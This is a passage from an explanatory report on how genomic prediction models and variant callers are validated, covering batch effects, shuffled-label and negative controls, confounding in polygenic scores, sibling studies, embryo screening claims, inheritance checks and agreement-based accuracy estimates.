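Doing all preprocessing inside each round of cross-validation, as Whalen and colleagues did with feature selection, would have stopped the test samples in the cancer study from influencing the training data. But it might not have removed the artificial values, because an adjustment for a sequencing centre, learned from training samples, would shift the zeros in that centre's training and test samples by the same amount. This approach would not have helped in the longevity study, because the errors were already in the data when they left the laboratory.

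Leaving out whole laboratories, hospitals or studies is a much stronger test. A model that recognises particular hospitals by their contaminants would do badly on hospitals it had never seen. For the longevity model, the equivalent would have been a test sample in which the same reliable chip was used for both the centenarians and the controls. In medicine, testing a finished model on data from elsewhere is called external validation.

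Such a test needs examples of each class from several places, which TCGA often lacks. But changing even one part of the data can help. When Sebastiani and colleagues replaced their controls with 867 people from a study of Parkinson's disease, the APOE variant was still linked to longevity, though a little less strongly, so a shared source of controls can't explain that result.

But no choice of held-out hospitals would have exposed the human DNA misread as bacterial, because Poore and colleagues ran every sample through the same database. If the amount of leftover human DNA differs between tumours, a model might use it to predict cancer type correctly in new hospitals. Researchers would then be wrong to attribute those correct predictions to bacteria.

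The surest way to deal with batch effects is to keep them from correlating with the labels. If the longevity team had used each chip for the same share of centenarians and controls, the misread variant in the example would have seemed equally common in both groups. In the cancer study, each centre would have had to process a similar mix of cancers. This is hard to arrange for samples that already exist, and statistics can't always correct the imbalance. If one centre handled only bladder cancer and another only breast cancer, no calculation can separate the differences between the cancers from the differences between the centres. Balancing the batches also doesn't remove errors that affect all samples equally, such as the false *Streptococcus*.

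### Shuffled labels and negative controls

In a shuffled-label test, researchers assign the labels to samples at random and repeat the whole analysis. The score should fall to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, the analysis is leaking information.

Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran such tests, and the scores fell as they should. They took this as strong evidence against systematic bias, but it is weak evidence against the kind at issue, because shuffling the cancer types breaks their link with hospitals and centres as well as with biology. A model that depended entirely on recognising hospitals would therefore pass, as would a longevity model that depended on the faulty chip.

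A more revealing version shuffles the labels only among samples from the same hospital, or among people whose DNA was read on the same chip. If a hospital contributed mainly bladder cancer samples, most of its samples would still have that label after the shuffle. Any score above chance then measures how well a model can predict the labels from the hospital alone.

Negative controls keep the labels but remove the biology from the inputs. Gihawi and colleagues' table of zeros was a negative control for the normalisation, and it directly revealed the artificial values. Their model based only on processing details was another, and it revealed that cancers were unevenly spread across hospitals. Laboratories can also process blank samples, which contain no tissue, so any microbes found in them must come from the reagents, the equipment or the staff.

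Researchers can check for misread human DNA by running purely human reads through the search for microbes, but they have to judge the error rate against the size of the signal they hope to find. Sepich-Poore and colleagues ran this control after the criticism, on a second method that they had used in 2020 to confirm their results. Only about 0.003% of the human reads matched a microbe. But by Ge and colleagues' figures, a typical whole-genome sample in TCGA has more than 500 million reads, nearly all of them human, so this error rate would produce about 16,000 false microbial reads per sample. Ge and colleagues found an average of 1,129 real or apparent reads of *Streptococcus* per sample.

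The longevity study could have used an equally simple control, comparing people of similar age and ancestry whose DNA had been read by different chips. If a variant seems far more common on one chip than on another, the difference is almost certainly a reading error. This check requires no centenarians, and it would probably have flagged the two variants that Stefánsson recognised, before anyone linked them to long life.

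## What does success in new people prove about a genetic risk score?

Success in new people shows that the score helps predict the trait in people like those tested. It doesn't show that the variants in the score affect the trait, because a person's variants also reflect who their parents are and where their ancestors lived. This limitation can be decisive or hardly matter, depending on how the score is used.

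### From an association study to a score

Polygenic scores come from genome-wide association studies (GWAS), which test millions of variants, one at a time, in a large group of people. For height, researchers fit a straight line relating each person's height to the number of copies of a variant that he or she carries (0, 1 or 2). The slope, β, is the estimated effect of one copy. With m variants, a person's score is

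score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₘxₘ

where x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant, and so on. Researchers often keep only the most strongly associated variant from each block that people inherit together. They also have to choose how strong an association must be to count. A strict cutoff leaves out many real effects, and a loose one lets in more noise.

To test the score, researchers calculate it for people who took no part in the GWAS and compare it with the trait they measured. The usual yardstick is R², the share of the trait's variance that the score explains:

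R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors)/(sum of squared differences from the average)

R² is 0 if the score does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 if every prediction is exact. Many papers report incremental R², the rise in R² when researchers add the score to a prediction that already uses facts such as age and sex.

*Identification and analysis of individuals who deviate from their genetically-predicted phenotype* (2023) tested a height score on 158,951 participants in UK Biobank, a study of about 500,000 UK residents. The score uses 3,198 variants, with effects estimated from 1.2 million people outside UK Biobank. It explained 31.6% of the variance in height, which is very good for a polygenic score, but individual predictions are still rough. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 6.7 cm, the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 6.7 × √(1 −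 0.316), or 5.5 cm.

As with other genomic models, a genetic risk score's test result depends on which people the researchers leave out of training. *Genome-wide association meta-analysis of age at onset of walking* (2025) reports an R² of 5.6% from cross-validation within one large cohort, but 3.0% to 3.4% when the researchers left out a whole cohort and tested the score there. The cohorts and the training data also differed, so the choice of whom to leave out may not explain the whole gap.

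### What a score can pick up

A direct effect is a change that a genetic variant causes in a trait of the person who carries it. *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects* (Howe, Nivard and colleagues, 2022) describes three other ways a variant and a trait can become associated.

Parents' variants can affect a child through the home. If some variants make people stay in school longer, parents who carry them may read more to their children, who also tend to inherit the variants. *Genetic nurture* (2025) cites a study by Kong and colleagues of variants that parents carried but did not pass on. A score based on these variants had 29.9% as much effect on the child's education as a score based on the variants the child inherited.

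Assortative mating means that people choose partners who resemble them. If tall people tend to have children with tall people, a child who inherits one height-increasing variant from the mother is more likely than average to inherit a different one from the father. The GWAS estimate for each variant then includes part of the other's effect. *Population phenomena inflate genetic associations of complex social traits* (2020) reports a correlation of 0.56 between spouses' levels of education, which induced a correlation of 0.18 between spouses at variants associated with education.

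The remaining source is population stratification, in which ancestry and environment vary together. A variant that is common in a well-fed region will be associated with height even if it has no effect on it.

A test in new people adds all of this up. Write a person's height as G + H + E + e, where G is the effect of the person's own variants, H that of the parental home, E that of the regional environment, and e everything unrelated to the score. If S is the score, then

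cov(S, height) = cov(S, G) + cov(S, H) + cov(S, E)

and R² is the square of this total divided by the variances of the score and of height. Assortative mating increases cov(S, G). New people from the same population have the same homes and regions, so all three terms survive in the held-out data, much as the shared bias b(x) did in the cancer study. The test measures only the total.

### A variant with no effect that predicts height

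Suppose half of a country's people live in the north and half in the south. A better diet makes northerners 4 cm taller on average, and heights within each region have a standard deviation of 6 cm. A genetic variant has no effect on height, but by historical accident, 70% of copies of the gene carry it in the north and 30% in the south.

Northerners carry 1.4 copies on average and southerners 0.6. Because people with more copies are more likely to be northerners, a GWAS that ignores region will estimate that each copy adds about 1.4 cm to height. The researchers then test this estimate in 10,000 new people drawn from the whole country. It explains 2.8% of the variance in height, far more than chance would produce in a sample that large.

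A score built from 20 such variants, each inherited independently, has an R² of 8.8%. Diet accounts for 10% of the variance in this country, so the score captures nearly all of diet's effect by predicting which region people live in. Its R² is zero within either region alone.

Replacing the sum with a neural network wouldn't help, because a network can also learn to recognise region from many variants at once.

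If the researchers knew everyone's region, they could include it in the GWAS and the false effect would disappear. Real ancestry varies more gradually, so they usually adjust for principal components, which summarise the main patterns of genetic similarity among the participants. Young (2024) notes in *Genome-wide association studies have problems due to confounding* that this often leaves some confounding. Researchers can see how stratification looks in real data by running a GWAS on people's place of birth, which their own DNA can hardly have caused. *Genetic architectures of brain-related traits are shaped by strong selective constraints* (2026) uses such a GWAS as a negative control, because most of its associations are expected to be false.

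### The case of natural selection on height

From 2012 onward, several studies reported that variants associated with greater height were more common in northern Europe than in the south, by more than chance could explain. The researchers concluded that natural selection had favoured height in the north. Most of the studies took their estimates of each variant's effect from GIANT, a consortium whose 2014 dataset combined 79 GWAS with 253,288 participants in total.

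Two teams repeated the analyses with effects estimated from UK Biobank. Berg, Harpak and colleagues (2019), in *Reduced signal for polygenic adaptation of height in UK Biobank*, tried four versions of the UK Biobank estimates, and the north–south gradient did not replicate with any of them. Sohail, Maier and colleagues (2019), in *Polygenic adaptation on height is overestimated due to uncorrected stratification*, also examined separate evidence that height-increasing variants had recently become more common in Britain. This signal had a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁵ with GIANT's estimates but was not significant with UK Biobank's.

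Yet the two sources agreed closely about the genetics of height, with a genetic correlation of 0.94 (1 would mean that the same variants had proportional effects in both). Berg and colleagues traced the problem to a pattern in the small disagreements, where variants more common in Britain than in Tuscany tended to have more positive effects in GIANT than in UK Biobank. This pattern explained only 6% of the variance in the disagreements, but it raised the scores of northern populations at hundreds of variants at once, as in the 20-variant example.

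GIANT was more exposed to stratification because its participants came from many countries. Sohail and colleagues add that some of its component studies were probably too small to detect and correct for fine differences in ancestry. A test of individual prediction would probably not have exposed the bias, because most of what GIANT measured was real and a score built from it would have predicted height well. The errors had accumulated in the differences between population averages, which the claim about selection depended on.

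### Comparing brothers and sisters

Comparing siblings removes stratification. Each parent has two copies of nearly every stretch of DNA and passes one to each child at random. If a northern mother in the example carries one copy of the useless variant, each of her children has an even chance of inheriting it, and all of them eat the northern diet, so siblings who inherit it will be no taller on average than siblings who don't. Siblings also have the same parents, so the parents' genes can't explain why one child has a higher score than another.

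Researchers can use this to build a score or to test one. To build one, Howe and colleagues measured how far each person differed from the average for their sibling group. If one sibling has two copies of a variant and the other has one, the average is 1.5 and the siblings differ from it by +0.5 and −0.5. To test an existing score, researchers check whether the sibling with the higher score tends to be taller. The 20-variant score would fail this test completely.

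Howe and colleagues applied the method to about 178,000 siblings from 19 studies and compared the results with those of an ordinary GWAS on the same people:

| Trait | Fall in estimated effects among siblings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Depressive symptoms | 50% | 18% to 82% |
| Educational attainment | 47% | 41% to 52% |
| Cognitive ability | 22% | 6% to 37% |
| Height | 10% | 8% to 12% |

There was little or no fall for body mass index (BMI), blood pressure and most molecular measurements, such as LDL cholesterol. *Comparing Within- and Between-Family Polygenic Score Prediction* (2019) used existing scores and got similar results for education and height. Its predictions of British school exam grades were 48.9% weaker within families than between them, while its 11.8% drop for height was not statistically significant. But its 48.0% drop for IQ was about twice what Howe and colleagues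 found for cognitive ability.

The loss is larger when expressed as explained variance, which depends on the square of the effect. If the effects on education shrink by 47%, only 0.53², or 28%, of the explained variance remains. Howe and colleagues' estimate of the share of variation in education explained by common variants fell by a similar proportion, from 13% to 4%. Chance determines which full sibling gets the higher score, so the remaining 4% is good evidence that some of the DNA differences affect schooling.

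The height research also showed that the method depends on correct software. A dataset of about 17,500 sibling pairs had seemed to confirm natural selection on height. Berg and colleagues found that it contained signs of stratification, which a correct sibling analysis should not show. The researchers who had produced the dataset traced the problem to a bug, and their corrected data showed no consistent sign of selection. Howe and colleagues later found evidence of selection for greater height in their own sibling data, so a weaker version of the original claim may be true.

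Sibling studies have weaknesses too. Siblings influence one another, and *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025) warns that some within-family methods underestimate direct effects. Veller and Coop (2023), in *Interpreting population and family-based genome-wide association studies in the presence of confounding*, show that correlations between variants, such as those that assortative mating creates, can bias even family-based estimates. The bias is often small for each variant but can build up in a score.

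The most practical problem with using siblings is sample size. Okbay, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Polygenic prediction of educational attainment within and between families*, used data from 3 million people, many times more than any collection of siblings. Researchers can use a large ordinary GWAS to choose the variants and re-estimate only their effects in siblings. Simulations in *Demographic history mediates the effect of stratification on polygenic scores* (2020) showed that the resulting scores can still contain stratification, because the choice of variants was already biased.

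### People unlike those in the study

Accuracy also falls when the new people differ from the GWAS participants. A GWAS usually finds a marker near the variant that affects the trait, and the two may occur together less often in another population. Some variants are also common in one population and rare in another. *Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (2025) tested scores for 52 traits, built from data on people of European ancestry. The scores kept on average 51% of their predictive power in people of South Asian ancestry, 37% in East Asian and 24% in African ancestries. Differences in variant frequency and in which variants occur together explained 82% of the loss for African ancestries but only 25% for South Asian ones, so most of the loss there must have other causes.

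How much accuracy a score loses depends on the trait. The loss was greater for height than for cholesterol in *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* (2026). It was especially large for smoking and other substance use in *Insights into the Cross-Population Transferability of Polygenic Scores for Substance Use* (2026), where scores kept 3.8% of their accuracy in people of African ancestry.

Genetic ancestry groups have no sharp boundaries. In *Polygenic scoring accuracy varies across the genetic ancestry continuum*, Ding, Hou and colleagues (2023) trained scores on white British people, applied them to 36,778 patients in Los Angeles, and measured each patient's genetic distance from the centre of the training group. Accuracy fell as distance increased, with an average correlation of −0.95 across 84 traits. Even among patients of European ancestry, accuracy was 14% lower in the most distant tenth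 than in the nearest tenth.

The accuracy in those figures is theoretical, calculated for each person from a model that assumes variants have the same effects in everyone. Ding and colleagues describe it as an upper bound. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Three open questions in polygenic score portability*, instead measured prediction errors in 69,500 held-out people. Genetic distance explained 0.51% of the variation in squared error for height. For most of the 15 traits studied, an index of social deprivation explained more of this variation than genetic distance did.

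The two results conflict less than they seem to. Suppose R² is 30% in one half of the test group and 10% in the other, a severe loss. The average squared error then rises from 70% to 90% of the trait's variance. But individual errors vary so much by chance that knowing which half a person belongs to would explain only about 0.8% of the variation in squared error, if the errors follow a bell curve. Distance can therefore greatly affect accuracy for a group but barely predict how wrong one person's prediction is. Wang and colleagues' comparison with deprivation is more surprising, because it suggests that ancestry is only part of the problem.

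Mostafavi, Harpak and colleagues (2020), in *Variable prediction accuracy of polygenic scores within an ancestry group*, had already found large differences in accuracy among white British people alone, which a single R² for "people of European ancestry" would not show. When the GWAS included all groups equally, incremental R² for BMI was 1.4 times as high in the youngest quarter of participants as in the oldest. For diastolic blood pressure, it was about 1.15 times as high in women as in men. For years of schooling, it was twice as high in the most deprived quarter as in the least deprived, but part of that gap may arise because sorting people by their adult circumstances also restricts how much their schooling varies.

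### When prediction is enough

Some researchers reply that a score doesn't have to explain anything. *Polygenic scores*, an article on prediction and explanation, separates the two aims and treats assortative mating as one of the factors that contribute to successful prediction. On this view, keeping only direct effects discards useful information.

For some purposes, a score only needs to predict. A hospital that wants to offer an extra scan to the tenth of its patients at highest risk of heart disease needs a score that identifies those patients, whether it reflects genetic effects on their arteries or differences in their upbringing. A held-out test on the hospital's own recent patients is the right kind of evidence for that, though it would take a clinical trial to show whether the scan helps them. The sibling results for cholesterol and blood pressure suggest that the distinction between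 genetic effects and upbringing is also small in practice for many clinical measurements.

Even then, the score should add something to what the hospital already knows. In the two-region example, where people live explains 10% of the variance in height, more than the 20-variant score does. And if the south adopted the northern diet, the score would stop working although nobody's DNA had changed. Mostafavi and colleagues likewise argue that the extra accuracy real scores get from family and social effects may not carry over to other groups, even of the same ancestry.

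The reply fails when someone needs to know what would happen if the DNA were different, such as when studying natural selection, explaining why two populations differ, or choosing between embryos.

### Choosing between embryos

Several companies now score embryos for couples using in vitro fertilisation. Nucleus Genomics offers predictions of height, BMI and intelligence (CBS News, *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing*), and its competitor Herasight screens for height, longevity and IQ (Stein, 2026, *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits*).

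A couple's embryos are siblings, so a score can help choose among them only to the extent that it predicts differences between siblings. Suppose a couple has five embryos and picks the one with the highest score for education. Mostafavi and colleagues cite an incremental R² of 10.6% for such a score among European-Americans, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.33. The standard deviation of scores among siblings is roughly 71% of that among unrelated people, and the highest of five scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Multiplying these three numbers suggests a gain of 0.27 standard deviations of schooling over a random choice. But if effects are 47% smaller among siblings, the expected gain is 0.14. A company that relied on the held-out R² from unrelated people would then overstate the gain nearly twofold, and by more for families of other ancestries.

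Nobody can yet check such promises against how the children turn out. Companies have sold these tests in the United States only since 2019, according to Medindia's *Hidden Ethical & Legal Risks in IVF Embryo Selection*, so the oldest children are still in primary school. The embryos that were not chosen may never become people, so no family can learn how a different choice would have turned out.

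Adult siblings are the best substitute for embryos. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* (2026) tested a breast cancer score on 184 sisters, some of whom had the disease, and found modest predictive performance. It then scored 1,722 embryos from couples who had undergone testing for single-gene disorders. How much the embryos differed in estimated risk depended mainly on the number of embryos a couple had, the parents' own scores, the score's limited power, and whether the family carried a single disease-causing variant.

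Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. In *Emerging embryo-selection technologies are currently 'little more than snake oil.'*, Martschenko and Trejo say this of most of the traits and diseases on offer, though they expect accuracy to improve. Their description seems too harsh for height, because about 90% of the estimated effect remains when siblings are compared. For any other trait, a buyer could reasonably ask the company for its results in adult siblings of similar ancestry.

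## What can be checked when nobody knows the right answer?

There are no reference labels for a patient's genome or an ancient migration. Researchers can still check an AI's answers against the rules of inheritance, repeat measurements, other methods, or new experiments. Each check catches only some mistakes, and the hardest to catch are those that several methods share.

### Parents and their children

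Outside the sex chromosomes, a child inherits one of each parent's two copies of every stretch of DNA, which limits the genotypes a mother, father and child can have together. Each person's genotype can be written as the number of copies of a variant he or she carries, which is 0, 1 or 2. If both parents carry 0, the child must carry 0. If one parent carries 0 and the other 2, the child must carry 1. Of the 27 combinations of genotypes for a mother, father and child, 12 break this inheritance rule.

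Researchers can apply this rule to a caller's output at millions of positions without knowing the family's true DNA. Whether it catches a mistake depends on whose genotype is wrong:

| True copies (mother, father, child) | Mistake | Reported copies | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | False variant in the child | 0, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 0, 0, 0 | False variant in the father | 0, 1, 0 | No |
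| 0, 1, 1 | Variant missed in the father | 0, 0, 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | Variant missed in the child | 0, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | Any mistake in the child | 1, 1, 0 or 1, 1, 2 | No |

*Application of Homozygosity Haplotype Analysis to Genetic Mapping* cites an estimate that checks on trios (two parents and a child) can detect at most 61% of genotyping errors.

Even a perfect variant caller would report some Mendelian violations, because every child has a few dozen new mutations and cultured cells acquire more. Wagner and colleagues found 2,502 violations among nearly 5 million variants in Genome in a Bottle's labels for HG002 and his parents. In 1,461 of them, HG002 carried one copy of a variant that neither parent had, as he would after a new mutation in him or in his cell line. The team inspected 20 of these 1,461, and all 20 seemed to be real.

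Duplicated DNA causes a more serious problem. When the reference genome is missing one copy of a duplicated stretch, small differences between the copies look like variants. If everyone has both copies on each chromosome, about half the reads at such a difference will show each letter, and a caller will report that the mother, father and child each carry one copy of a variant. The combination 1, 1, 1 is allowed, so this false variant passes the check in every trio. According to the review *Beyond the Human Genome Project*, badly represented duplications have been among the most common errors in the standard reference.

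Data from a large family can expose genotypes that are wrong even though several pipelines agree on them. In *A reference data set of 5.4 million phased human variants*, Eberle, Fritzilas and colleagues studied two parents and their 11 children. They worked out which parts of each parent's chromosomes each child had inherited, and ran six software pipelines on the sequencing data. At 334,652 single-letter variants, at least two pipelines gave the same genotypes for all 13 people, but the inheritance pattern ruled those genotypes out. At 191,087 of these, everyone in the family seemed to carry one copy of the variant. If both parents really carried one copy, each child would have an even chance of carrying exactly one, so the chance that all 11 would do so is 1 in 2,048. Eberle and colleagues concluded that most of these 191,087 variants lie in real duplications.

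This family has an advantage over a trio because a single child inherits only two of the parents' four chromosome copies, as *Human de novo mutation rates from a four-generation pedigree reference* points out. But even with 11 children, the test misses some errors. In one duplication on chromosome 1, 242 suspicious variants failed the test and 16 others passed, because the combined reads can happen to produce genotypes that fit. False variants of this kind can also get into reference labels. Wagner and colleagues found 326 of the all-carrier variants in the version 4.2.1 labels for HG002. Of the ten they examined, five were in possible duplications that the labels perhaps should have excluded.

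Labels checked against family inheritance can also be used to improve a variant caller. *The Platinum Pedigree* (Kronenberg, Olson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer set of these labels, and retraining DeepVariant on them reduced its genotyping errors by 34%.

The inheritance check is not an independent test of a caller that already uses the family relationships. In *A Likelihood-Based Framework for Variant Calling and De Novo Mutation Detection*, inheritance violations at about 10 reads per position fell from 4.9 per thousand to 1.9 per million when the caller analysed each family jointly. Part of the improvement is probably real, since a parent's reads are evidence about the child. But such a caller treats violations as very unlikely, so it will rarely report one even where its calls are wrong.

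### Repeating the measurement

Another option is to sequence the same person twice. Suppose each run makes a false call at one position in 100,000, at random. Over 3 billion positions, each run would have about 30,000 false calls, but on average the two runs would share fewer than one, so nearly all of them would show up as disagreements. *Quartet DNA reference materials and datasets for comprehensively evaluating germline variant calling* combines this idea with a check on inheritance, using DNA from identical twins and their parents. A variant counts as a violation if the twins don't share it or the parents could not have passed it on.

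Errors caused by the reference genome recur in every run and in other individuals. *Characterization of single-nucleotide variation in Indian-origin rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)* calls this "false validation". A hidden duplication makes one animal seem to carry a variant, and the same error in two more animals then seems to confirm it. The researchers counted the reads at 306,782 variants for which all three animals seemed to carry one copy. A hidden duplication should show more reads than normal, because reads from several places are mapped to one. The counts were normal, which is good evidence that few of these variants came from duplications. This check needs no labels, and it would also expose the false variant that passed in every trio.

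A second sequencing technology can catch errors that are specific to one type of machine. Researchers compared variants found with accurate long reads against an older version of the Genome in a Bottle labels, which came mainly from short reads. Wagner and colleagues report that 20 of the 60 apparent false positives examined were likely errors in the labels. In 12 of those, the aligner had placed short reads from only one of the person's two chromosome copies, because the other copy had too many variants close together. Repeating the short-read sequencing would probably have given the same wrong answer.

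The team checked the newer labels with Sanger sequencing, an older method that reads one chosen stretch of DNA at a time. It confirmed more than 1,500 variants in difficult, medically important genes and contradicted five. As Eberle and colleagues note, rechecking reported variants measures precision but not recall, since nobody knows where to look for the variants a caller missed.

Two technologies can still share an error if researchers compare both with the same faulty reference. Aganezov, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *A complete reference genome improves analysis of human genetic variation*, measured this with CHM13, a cell line whose two copies of the genome are practically identical. If a caller reports a variant on only one copy, it has either made a mistake or found a mutation that arose in the cell line. The researchers compared the standard reference with long reads from CHM13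 and with short reads simulated from its sequence. They found 908 regions with clusters of these one-copy variants, 541 of which appeared with both kinds of reads. Even long reads, which are much easier to place in repetitive DNA, can't be placed correctly if their part of the genome is missing from the reference.

CHM13 has since become the basis of a complete reference genome. When Aganezov and colleagues switched to it, tens of thousands of false variants per person disappeared. But the typical number of inheritance violations across 602 trios fell only from 8,879 to 7,484, which suggests that the trio check had missed most of the false variants.

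### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Researchers can also run several callers on the same data and measure how often they agree. Under strong assumptions, the agreement rates alone are enough to work out how accurate each caller is.

Suppose three callers answer yes or no at the same sites, and half of the sites really have a variant. Each caller is equally accurate on both kinds of site, and the callers make their mistakes independently. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that callers 1 and 2 are right. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

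a₁₂ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Now let e = 2p − 1, which is 0 for a caller that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives

2a₁₂ − 1 = (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1) = e₁e₂

Three callers form three pairs, which gives three equations with three unknowns. Combining them gives

e₁² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1)/(2a₂₃ − 1)

If every pair of callers agrees on 82% of sites, 2a − 1 is 0.64 for each pair, so e is 0.8 and every caller is 90% accurate. The equations also work when the callers differ in accuracy. Agreement rates of 86% for callers 1 and 2, 77% for 1 and 3, and 74% for 2 and 3 imply accuracies of 95%, 90% and 80% for callers 1, 2 and 3. The equations have a second solution in which every e is negative, because three callers that are each right only 10% of the time would also agree on 82% of sites, so the researchers have to assume that the callers are better than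 guessing.

Independence is the riskier assumption. Suppose all three callers give the same wrong answer on 10% of sites, perhaps because the reference is missing sequence, and are independently 90% accurate on the others. Any two callers agree on all of the first 10% and on 82% of the remaining sites, so agreement rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.82 = 83.8%. The formula now gives e = √0.676 = 0.822, or an accuracy of 91%, but the true accuracy is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Without the shared mistakes, both would be 90%.

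### Methods that allow for more complicated errors

Dawid and Skene introduced a more general method in 1979 that allows a caller to have different error rates at sites with a real variant and sites without one. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013) explain how it works in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*. The program starts with a guess at the true answers, often the majority vote, and estimates each caller's error rates against that guess. It then guesses again, giving more weight to the better callers, and repeats both steps until the answers stop changing. The final answers can be poor if the first guess is poor.

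Parisi and colleagues propose a different calculation, based on how strongly each pair of callers' answers vary together. When positives and negatives are unequal in number, this covariance is

q₁₂ = (2π₁ − 1)(2π₂ − 1)(1 − b²)

where π is the average of a caller's accuracy on positives and on negatives, and b is the share of positives minus the share of negatives. The factor 1 − b² is the same for every pair, so the researchers can rank the callers without knowing it. They also analysed what happens when some callers form a "cartel" that aims at the same wrong answers. The cartel leaves a second pattern in the table of covariances, and the method copes with it if the cartel is small. But if nearly all callers make the same mistakes, as they might with a faulty reference genome, the mistakes will look like the truth.

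In 1980 Hui and Walter showed that two tests are enough to estimate error rates without knowing the right answers, if researchers run both tests on two populations. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the conditions: the disease must be more common in one population than in the other, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests' errors must be independent. The results then provide six independent frequencies, from which researchers can calculate the six unknowns (two error rates for each test, plus how common the disease is in each population). A genomics team might use two parts of the genome as its populations, but callers are less accurate in repetitive DNA, so their accuracy could differ between the two parts. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) instead forms the two populations from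 cases that a model scored differently, to check the model's predicted probabilities against unreliable labels.

With three tests, the data can't reveal dependence between the tests, because the usual model has seven unknowns and the data supply only seven independent frequencies. With four tests, a check is possible but unreliable. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 datasets in which tests 1 and 2 tended to miss the same patients. The standard checks identified that pair 10% to 12% of the time and wrongly identified tests 3 and 4 50% to 65% of the time. The analysis typically overestimated the sensitivity of the two dependent tests (the share of ill patients they detect) by about 9 percentage points, and sometimes by as much as 40. It also underestimated how often the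 two independent tests were right about healthy people. Researchers can add terms for dependence to the model, but it may then have more unknowns than the data can determine, as Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021) note in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*.

Comparing pipelines is still useful for finding positions that need another look. *Functional equivalence of genome sequencing analysis pipelines enables harmonized variant calling* compared five pipelines on 100 genomes. Genotypes were inconsistent with inheritance at about 0.3% of the sites where pipelines agreed and at 22% to 24% of those where they disagreed. The 0.3% doesn't include any errors that the pipelines share and inheritance checks can't catch.

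Using one AI to check another has the same weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was 84.3% accurate, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. These models were not analysing DNA, so the figures don't carry over directly. But agents that analyse DNA are often built on language models, so a second agent's agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

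### Adding a small number of labels

*Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) proves that unlabelled data can't fully replace labelled data in estimating a model's error rate. Suppose two possible sets of correct answers agree on every labelled case but differ on unlabelled ones. A model trained on those labels will give the same answers in either case, so those answers can't show which set is right, even though the model's error rate depends on it.

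Labeling a small share of the items can make an estimate much more accurate. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports a simulation in which a language model repeatedly judged whether items belonged to a category, and the researchers estimated how common the category was. When the model accepted items outside the category more often than items in it, the estimate without labels was 30 percentage points too high. Labels for 10% of the items almost eliminated this bias.

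Prediction-powered inference combines labelled and unlabelled data. Researchers average the AI's predictions over many unlabelled cases, then correct the result by the average error they measure on a few labelled ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this to measures such as the AUROC. In an example with data on wine, the extended method roughly halved the standard error. Achieving the same reduction without it would take about four times as many labels.

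The labelled cases have to be a random sample, and their labels have to come from a method that doesn't share the AI's mistakes. In the example of the three callers that fail together, a reliable check of 200 random sites would give an accuracy of around 81%, with a 95% interval from about 76% to 86%. This interval excludes the 91% calculated from agreement.

### Asking the same question twice

DNA has two strands, and each determines the other, because A always pairs with T and C with G. ACCG on one strand is CGGT when read along the other. A model that predicts whether a stretch of DNA is an enhancer should therefore give the same answer for both strands. If it gives a probability of 0.9 for one and 0.3 for the other, at least one answer is off by 0.3 or more, whatever the correct probability is.

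With the inheritance rule too, researchers know how the true answers must be related without knowing the answers themselves. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes such checks for models that are better than the people judging them. The checks are relevant to DNA models because no expert can look at a million letters and say how active the genes will be.

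Fluri and colleagues' clearest example is Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than any human. If a position has no pawns and neither player can castle, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change who is winning, so Leela should give both versions the same score. They tested this on 200,000 such positions. Leela's scores range from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and in 0.6% of cases its scores for equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. When they used a search program to look for failures instead of picking positions at random, they found up to nine times as many. Testing only random inputs can therefore miss many failures.

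The researchers also asked GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, to forecast events. For 10.9% of questions, its probabilities that an event would and would not happen added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. Instructing it to consider both versions of the question cut this to 2.9%. But with that instruction, its answers became slightly less consistent when they reworded questions, so passing one check is weak evidence that a model would pass others.

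A model can pass every such check and still be wrong. For example, a model that gives every stretch of DNA a probability of 0.5 gives the same answer for both strands. Developers can average a model's answers for the two strands, which makes them match even if both were wrong. Some checks can't fail. If a variant's score is the model's output with the variant minus its output without it, swapping the two sequences always reverses the sign.

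### Simulated genomes and added DNA

A laboratory can add synthetic DNA of known sequence to a patient's sample and check whether the analysis reports it correctly. This DNA goes through the same chemistry, sequencing machine and software as the patient's, so if pieces are missing or come out wrong, something went wrong in that run. But a short synthetic piece that matches only one place is easy to identify, so getting it right is little evidence that the analysis is right about the repetitive parts of the patient's genome.

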